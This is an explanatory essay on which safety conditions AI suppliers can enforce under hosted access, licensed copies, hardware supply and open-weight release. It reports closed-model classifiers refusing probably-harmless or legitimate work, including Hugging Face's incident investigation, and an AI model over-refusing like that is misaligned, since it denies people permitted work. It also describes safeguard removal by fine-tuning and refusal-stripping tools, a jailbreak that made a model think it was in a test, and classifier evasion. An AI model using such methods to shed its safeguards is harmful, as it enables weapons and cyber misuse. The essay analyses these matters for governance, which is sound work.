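# Safety conditions on AI transfers: what controlled access can enforce and open-weight release cannot

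## What is transferred, and what a safety condition needs

When a state or company gives another party access to a capable AI model, it can attach safety conditions, which are terms on what the recipient may do with the model, who may use it, who watches for misuse and when the access ends. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI offer states access in return for restraint, and the safety of that offer depends on these terms. The supplier also faces competition from several developers that publish models anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, puts the best of these models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

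### Weights, and the safeguards in and around them

In the fullest kind of transfer, the recipient gets a file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numerical parameters that were adjusted as the model learned from text, images and other data. The first stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running the finished model costs far less. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in total at the time, plus servers. Most private individuals could not afford that, but a ministry or a well-funded criminal group could.

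Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to make a general model better at reading X-rays. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than the original training, and anyone who has the weights and some skill can do it.

Developers build safeguards in two places. They train some into the weights, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. They run others around the model, such as classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), usage logs and account bans. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A ChatGPT customer gets the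 whole system, but someone who receives a weights file gets only the model and can choose whether to rebuild the surrounding safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a developer supplies filters with the file, anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. The trained-in safeguards are transferred with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them.

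Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that for a technology with many uses, no level of disclosure lets people do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they thought were too often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got nothing out of it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. A weights file is information, which people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool, which people can use without seeing the file. A supplier can therefore keep the information and let people use the tool only in certain ways.

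### Four forms of transfer

With hosted access, the model stays on computers operated by the supplier or a cloud company it trusts. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The supplier keeps control of the copy, whoever runs the computers can see the requests and answers, and users cannot alter the weights themselves. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights, but Solaiman and colleagues warn that this can still override safeguards, so the supplier needs to monitor fine-tuning too. Hosted access also makes the recipient dependent on the supplier, because the model can change without notice and sensitive data pass through somebody else's machines.

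A licensed copy is a set of weights that the supplier delivers to a named recipient under contract, without publishing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a version between states, in which a licensed company or public agency in each participating country receives the model through a secure transfer. That body could then fine-tune the model and offer API access domestically. The recipient holds the copy, sees how it is used and can change it. The supplier sees what the contract entitles it to see, if the recipient reports honestly. The copy could also be stolen, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats extremely strong information security at the licensed bodies as a minimum.

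A supplier might regain some control through a technical lock, by encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips holding an authorised key. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such methods conceptually promising but finds no demonstration at the scale of a frontier model. Without one, a supplier that licenses a copy of the weights has to rely on trust and inspection.

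Supplying chips or data-centre capacity gives the recipient the means to run or train a model of its own choosing, but no model changes hands. The supplier has more control if it rents out the hardware than if it sells it. A buyer installs the chips in its own building, where by default the seller cannot see how they are used. A renter works on somebody else's machines, so the operator knows who the renter is, can measure how much computing it uses and can cut it off. Neither arrangement lets the chip supplier repair the model that runs on the hardware. A recipient that combines bought chips with downloaded weights may need no model supplier at all.

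Open-weight release means publishing the weights, so anyone who downloads them has a copy they can run unseen and change. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users by capability, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf bypass tools to organisations with the resources of a developer. One release reaches all of them, and the more capable groups can strip the safeguards and upload the result for the rest. Safety training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that still applies after release, and it lasts only as long as it survives further training. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that an organisation running the weights itself may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle.

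The recipient may see all this as an advantage. Microsoft argues that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on a single provider, though it concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A government has the same reasons to want them, and also worries about sovereignty. It would see many of the conditions a supplier can enforce as foreign control.

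A supplier can also move from one form to another over time. In 2026, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and finally it published the full weights. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI co-wrote. Once a supplier has published a model's weights, nobody can close the model again.

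### Six conditions and what each one needs

A *use restriction* limits the purposes for which the recipient may use the model. The supplier can block a forbidden use only with a safeguard that the user cannot remove, which requires control of the copy. It can detect the use afterwards only if it can see what users do, and it can punish the use only if it can identify the user and has something to withhold. A licence by itself provides none of these. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence terms explicitly prohibited military use.

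*Customer verification* means checking who a user is, and whom they work for, before granting access. Whoever does this must control the copy, so they can block unverified users, and keep records that tie each account to a real person or organisation. Checking once is not enough, because account keys can be leaked or stolen. With a licensed copy, the supplier can verify the licensee but relies on the licensee to verify all other users.

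*Misuse monitoring* means looking for signs of harm in how people use the model. It requires seeing what users do and knowing who they are. Identity matters because attackers can break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and put each piece in a separate conversation, a technique that Bengio and colleagues illustrate with two harmless-sounding questions about a car's ignition. A reviewer who cannot tell that both came from one person has little chance of spotting the plan. Tse and colleagues describe providers' view of actual downstream use as narrow, so even a host sees only part of it. Monitoring is also surveillance, which a foreign government will probably mind more than a private customer does.

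*Repair* means correcting a faulty safeguard, or other dangerous behaviour, in a model already in use. Of everything on the list, it most clearly depends on control of the copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI had no way to reverse. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it, and the users who worry the developer most are the least likely to do so.

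*Withdrawal* means ending access to a model already in use. A host can do this by closing the recipient's account. If the recipient has a copy, the supplier has to disable or recover the file. Without a working lock, the supplier has to ask the recipient to delete it and then find a way to verify that they did. For public models, platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, can take down the download page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

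The supplier of a copy can still withhold the next version, technical support and more chips. How much pressure that exerts depends on how quickly the old copy loses its value. A company that competes on quality will feel the pressure within months, but a security service may not care if its copy already does the job.

The *ban on onward transfer* forbids the recipient to pass the model, or its abilities, to anyone the supplier has not approved. It protects the other five conditions, because rules that bind one recipient achieve little if a second party holds the same model without them. Shevlane notes that a donor cannot take information back and that recipients can easily pass it on, so the supplier needs control of the copy to enforce this ban too. Hosted access comes closest to enforcing it because the user has no file to give away, but the model's abilities can still be copied through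 its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities, and Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 examples.

A supplier can write nearly all of these conditions into nearly any agreement. Far fewer of them can be enforced after delivery.

| Condition | What enforcement needs | Hosted access | Licensed copy | Chips or data-centre capacity | Open-weight release |
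|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Control of the copy to block; sight of use to detect | Written: yes. Enforced: largely, through classifiers and account bans | Written: yes. Enforced: only through inspection or the recipient's good faith | Written: yes. Enforced: weakly; an operator can evict a tenant, a seller sees nothing | Written: yes, in the licence. Enforced: hardly ever |
| Customer verification | Known users; a gate in front of the model | Written: yes. Enforced: yes, apart from shared or stolen accounts | Written: yes. Enforced: for the licensee, not for its customers | Written: yes. Enforced: for the buyer or tenant only | Written: yes, as a sign-up before download. Enforced: no, once someone re-uploads the file |
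| Misuse monitoring | Sight of use; known users | Written: yes. Enforced: yes, as far as requests and answers reveal intent | Written: yes, as a duty to keep and share logs. Enforced: only if the logs are honest | Written: yes. Enforced: slightly for rented capacity, hardly at all for sold chips | Written: as a request to report misuse. Enforced: no |
| Repair | Control of the copy | Written: yes. Enforced: yes, for all users at once | Written: yes, as a duty to install fixes. Enforced: only through inspection | Does not arise, because the supplier provides no model | Written: yes, as a duty to update. Enforced: no |
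| Withdrawal | Control of the copy, or a means of cutting supply | Written: yes. Enforced: yes | Written: yes, as a duty to delete. Enforced: only against future versions and support | Written: yes. Enforced: at once for rented capacity; for sold chips, only against future deliveries | Written: yes. Enforced: no, beyond removal from download sites |
| Ban on onward transfer | Control of the copy | Written: yes. Enforced: for the weights, only partly for abilities | Written: yes. Enforced: only through the recipient's security and honesty | Written: yes. Enforced: only if someone can check where the chips are | Makes no sense, because anyone may already have a copy |

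The licensed copy is the hard case to judge because nearly everything about it depends on the recipient's conduct. Its safety therefore depends on whether the recipient is the party the supplier fears.

### Three safety aims

A bargain that trades access for restraint may have up to three safety aims, and they put the recipient in quite different positions.

One aim of safety conditions is to keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, away from criminals and terrorists. The supplier and recipient mostly share this aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", since the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse them after release. A recipient government with competent security could do much of the checking on its own territory,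 and a licensed copy in a well-guarded facility might be good enough.

A supplier may also want to keep the recipient state itself from diverting the model to weapons or repression. Checks run by the recipient are then worth little, so the supplier needs to monitor use itself, in the government work that states are least willing to show to foreigners.

The remaining aim is to keep access conditional, so that the recipient has a continuing reason to honour its promises, such as not training dangerous models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals that use shared AI technology as an inducement to join, including one in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such an inducement works only while the supplier can still withdraw it, and a permanent copy gives the recipient most of the benefit on the first day. Even with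 hosted access, a recipient that is cut off loses at most the difference between the supplier's model and the best one it could download instead. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by only six to twelve months.

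## Open-weight releases: safeguards removed and safeguards built in

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that reach every user are those trained into the weights. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, tested whether these safeguards could be removed. The newspaper used a program from GitHub to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times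 report.

### What the figures count

The newspaper gave no price for the removal, but it cannot have cost much, since it was done with downloadable software and an ordinary computer. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says the hardware needed is a laptop costing about $400. That can only be true of small models, because the largest open ones need a server with several data-centre chips, whether or not anyone has altered them.

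The man who wrote the program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and he has an interest in reporting large ones. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one person can download many models and automated systems download them too.

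NPR found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Around the start of October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000. CBS searched the site for the usual name for such models, and one original model can account for many of the entries it counted. The tenfold growth since 2024 is probably more informative than any of the totals.

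The tests show that the altered models answered, but not that the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker who already had a search engine. Evidence of real misuse is limited and anecdotal. NPR mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended removal software to someone planning scam calls. Nobody can tell how typical these cases are, because the models run on private computers.

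### Why trained-in refusals are fragile

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Safety training, which comes later and is much shorter, teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them mostly intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities.

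A user of a hosted model can only try to get past its refusals with prompts, but someone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals. This is quick because the model already has the dangerous knowledge. The model also loses little quality. When OpenAI researchers removed the refusals from one of their own models, it declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

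Developers have tried to make safety training hard to undo, with limited success. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, often fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. In their own experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and one of the strongest known protections quickly stopped working, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its records could weaken the safeguards without intending to or noticing.

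A user who holds the weights also controls the standing instructions that a developer normally places before every conversation. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard interfered with these instructions in Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so that the model responded as if it were running in a safe test environment. According to CBS News, Kimi then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. The exercise took a week, and Mindgard reported its findings to Moonshot but received no reply. Hosted models are vulnerable to similar tricks, but a host that learns of one can block it for all users.

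### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, knowing that people would remove its safeguards. It delayed the release in July for more safety testing and went ahead in August. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. They therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

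They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not afford to train a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it rarely refused. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions with the help of a web browser, because browsing had raised scores in OpenAI's earlier tests. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 practice challenges like those in hacking competitions and blocked the websites that contained the solutions.

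They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three of the leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model from OpenAI. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model by getting around its safeguards. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates any lead that gpt-oss had over them.

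In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger than the other open models. It led most clearly on a test in which PhD biologists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used and introduced errors for the model to explain. On the other three internal tests, at least one rival came close. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest, and it scored below human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

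The cyber training achieved very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and in five simulated computer networks every model, including o3, failed completely without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from anything specific to hacking.

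OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI considered in deciding whether to release the weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models generally. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and it published the weights.

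The question about High capability is the stricter of the two, and OpenAI applied it differently to hosted products. In July 2025, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent while treating it as High capability in biology, because the company could put safeguards around a hosted system. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

I would be wrong to read too much precision into the results, and the researchers do not.

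They used little training data and simple tools, and some of the scores had wide margins of error. They also did not try to teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, which a patient attacker might do.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object instead that OpenAI's comparison uses a shifting standard, tied to the company's own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio ran tests, but the decision stayed with OpenAI. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

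### What newer open models have changed

The open models in OpenAI's comparison are no longer near the frontier. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published in July with the American start-up's own open model, lists scores for a later generation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line, the open model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, while two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 84.6% and 89.5%. The gap was wider on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, where GLM 5.2 scored 62.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. Moonshot claims that its newer open model, Kimi K3, beats both closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but concedes that they are stronger overall.

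This matters most for the cyber half of OpenAI's study. The researchers blamed the poor results mainly on general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks with tools, and open models have since become much better at such tasks. A high score on a command-line test does not prove that a model can break into a network, but the reassuring result of August 2025 is weak evidence about the open models of 2026.

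The newer models also affect OpenAI's two questions in opposite ways. As open models improve, a developer can more easily show that its own release adds little to what people can already download, but it has more difficulty showing that the release stays below a fixed danger threshold. A developer that considers only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models make possible, can publish anything its competitors have already matched. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of small steps could carry open models to High capability without any single release appearing responsible. They thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

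### Inkling and the staged release

Thinking Machines, led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. Its staff ran evaluations covering weapons, cyberattacks and everyday misuse, including harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations received early access and looked for problems such as help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts by the model to deceive. As a further test, the company fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done.

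Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) calls such a finding important but not sufficient, so the company also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The published conclusion rests on a comparison with other open models, and the model card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals. Outsiders can check much less of this safety case than of OpenAI's.

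Thinking Machines staged only part of its Inkling release. It put the full weights of Inkling on Hugging Face on launch day but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It previewed the smaller model and promised to release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released them on 30 July, fifteen days after launch.

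The smaller model may well matter more for misuse. It scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, another software test, compared with 77.6% for the larger model, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). In compressed form it runs on two Nvidia H200 chips, while the larger one needs eight. Far more people can afford two chips, so a delay for testing made sense, even if two weeks is not long.

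The July essay describes a fuller version of staging for future models. Thinking Machines would first offer monitored access through an API, or fine-tuning on its own computers, and would vet defenders of computer systems so that they could prepare. It would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and might hold a model back until defences had improved. The company would have most of a host's powers until the final stage, when it would give them up, so staging helps through what the developer learns and what defenders fix before then.

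The essay also raises the possibility of separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, so that a developer could publish a capable model that was poor at, say, weapons biology. Thinking Machines suggests that changes to the training data or later training might achieve this for dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, but describes the idea as an open research question. Inkling's model card mentions filtering the training data for safety, among other purposes, but not what the company removed or what difference it made. Thinking Machines wants this separation but has not yet shown that Inkling has it.

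### Filtering the training data

The best evidence on separation comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In this approach, the developer removes a subject from the model's training text instead of training the model to refuse questions about it. As EleutherAI writes in a blog post of the same name, a model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question.

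O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, such as the names of pathogens. In one version, they discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. In another, they ran a classifier on some of these documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

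The researchers used multiple-choice questions about related but mostly harmless biology as a stand-in instead of testing actual weapons skills. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities showed no visible decline.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier protections had failed after a few hundred steps at most. Further training on Wikipedia text, which had broken one of those protections, made no difference to the filtered models.

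The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The test questions and the biology texts behind them belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That difficulty would slow down an amateur or a small group but would not stop a state with its own biologists, so filtering does not help a supplier whose worry is the recipient government.

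A user can also defeat filtering, with far less effort, by supplying the missing knowledge, for example by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They then gave their own models each question together with the abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. The filter had removed certain facts from the training data, but the models had learned to read, summarise and reason from everything else, and they could apply those skills to any text they were given.

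Another protection, called circuit-breaking, partly closes this gap by disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Models with both protections resisted answering the questions even when given text containing the answers. But no combination of protections held up when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

The researchers argue in their defence that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. That is a fair reply for an isolated fact, but a weaker one for a user who needs help understanding and applying a paper. They also see an advantage for hosts, who could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database open only to trusted users. In an open release the same gap is a weakness, because the user decides what to connect to the model.

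### Does filtering work on larger models?

OpenAI's experience gives some reason for doubt. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once they had removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the text is much milder than removing it, so the two studies may not conflict. Even so, O'Brien finds OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with the positive ones and asks for more public research (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). The disagreement is hard to settle because developers who say they filter their data rarely explain how.

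A reader of O'Brien's post objected that a model that knows a lot of chemistry and biology and reasons well should be able to work out what the filter removed. If so, filtering would become less effective as models improved.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its experiments removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and the effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, over 500 times as many, and nobody can safely assume that the trend continues that far.

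Filtering can also make a model less useful for medicine. Doctors and vaccine researchers need much of the biology that worries security officials, so a state that joined an agreement in the hope of better medicine would be dissatisfied with a model that lacked it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without any dangerous knowledge might also be too "naive" to notice that someone was using it for harm.

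Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Cyberattacks may also be hard to prevent this way. OpenAI's results suggest that success in them depends heavily on planning, persistence and skill with tools, and a developer can hardly remove those abilities from a model it wants to sell for programming.

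Filtered material can also get back into the training data through text generated by other models, so a developer who trains on such text has to filter it along with books and websites. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used text from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase.

### What licences and hosts can still do

Once the weights are public, the developer's main legal tool is the licence. Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose. It encourages companies that build on Inkling to add content filters, limit the rate of requests and monitor use, but the licence does not require them to. A stricter licence, such as the one in which Meta prohibited military use, at least gives the developer grounds to sue. The threat of a lawsuit may well influence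 a company with assets and a reputation, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous user and even less likely to deter a foreign army.

Hosting platforms have more practical power. Hugging Face can restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, and removing a download page deters casual users. The thousands of models on the site with their safeguards removed suggest that it uses this power sparingly. It has reason to, since security researchers use such models to study attacks and the police can use them to simulate a terrorist plot.

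After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. A rule against every model with weakened refusals would restrict legitimate users like Hugging Face as well as criminals.

GitHub, by contrast, prohibits content that directly supports active attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it sees educational value and a net benefit to security. The developer of the removal program told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if platforms start taking down altered models. He objects to a small group of companies deciding what a model may output, and fears that otherwise only the powerful would have unrestricted models. Because of efforts like his, a platform that delists a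 model can expect it to reappear elsewhere.

Companies that run open models for paying customers offer one more point of control. Many users will never buy eight H200 chips to run a model like Inkling themselves, and will reach it through such a company or through Thinking Machines' own fine-tuning service. These businesses can check customers, filter requests and close accounts, as other hosts can. But a customer who dislikes the checks can take the same weights to a less strict provider or run them on their own machines. The checks therefore restrain people who value convenience, and they restrain fewer people when the model is smaller and easier to run privately.

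Özcan and colleagues accept that technical safeguards will leave some risk and want to prepare the likely targets, for instance through stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also propose common standards for release, with tougher conditions for more capable models. Such standards would have to apply before publication, when a developer can still filter the data, attack its own model, let outsiders test it, offer hosted access for a trial period and, if the results are bad, decide not to publish. An international agreement could require all of this and provide for inspections. After publication, the developer can issue a better version, ask platforms to remove the old one and sue the users it can find, but it cannot make anyone who already has a copy update it, report on its use or give it back.

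## Verified access: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

A developer that keeps a model on computers it controls can offer it to different users on different terms. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend important software. OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Both companies therefore have to decide which users qualify as defenders.

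### Mythos for defenders, Fable for everyone else

The arrangement began in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic decided against a general release.

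Anthropic set up a programme for defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and expected partners to share what they learned as far as they could. It wanted to give defenders a head start before models of similar ability became widely available.

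Fable 5 was Anthropic's way of selling such a model to everyone else. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that uses software flaws to break in). They also block ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. When the classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

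Because of the margin, someone who tricks the classifiers slightly will probably reach only harmless material, but ordinary programmers and unverified defenders also have some requests refused. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks, so the boundary between Fable and Mythos makes misuse harder but cannot rule it out.

### Astra and the Daybreak programme

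GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra combined flaws in a browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer.

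OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow within days. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though not always. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch requests the model fails to refuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

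Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for most defensive work and mainly loosens the filters around a general model. Red is for authorised attacks that test systems, and gives access to models OpenAI trained specially for cyber work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of the Red models, completed 95.0%.

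The first two figures are nearly the same, which suggests that removing the outer filters had little effect on these requests and that the refusals came mostly from the model's training. The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive tasks, where Blue may help much more.

OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities through Blue after the first testers. In late November 2026, however, Astra's standard safeguards still applied to organisations with only Blue approval. OpenAI required Red approval for fewer refusals, and individuals could not apply for it. That month, OpenAI also released a newer model with its own Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited group of Red customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

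### What the checks establish

Anthropic publishes detailed rules for applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has covered Mythos models as well as less capable ones. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. The check ties an account to a real person on the day of the application, but cannot establish what that person intends or who will be using the account a month later. Anthropic also had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time when a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, so it suspended both models for everyone.

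The next check is on the employer. An administrator applies on the organisation's behalf and gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for more from red teams, groups that test systems by attacking them with permission. An in-house team might provide a current security certificate for the company and evidence of the team members' qualifications. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show proof of recent work.

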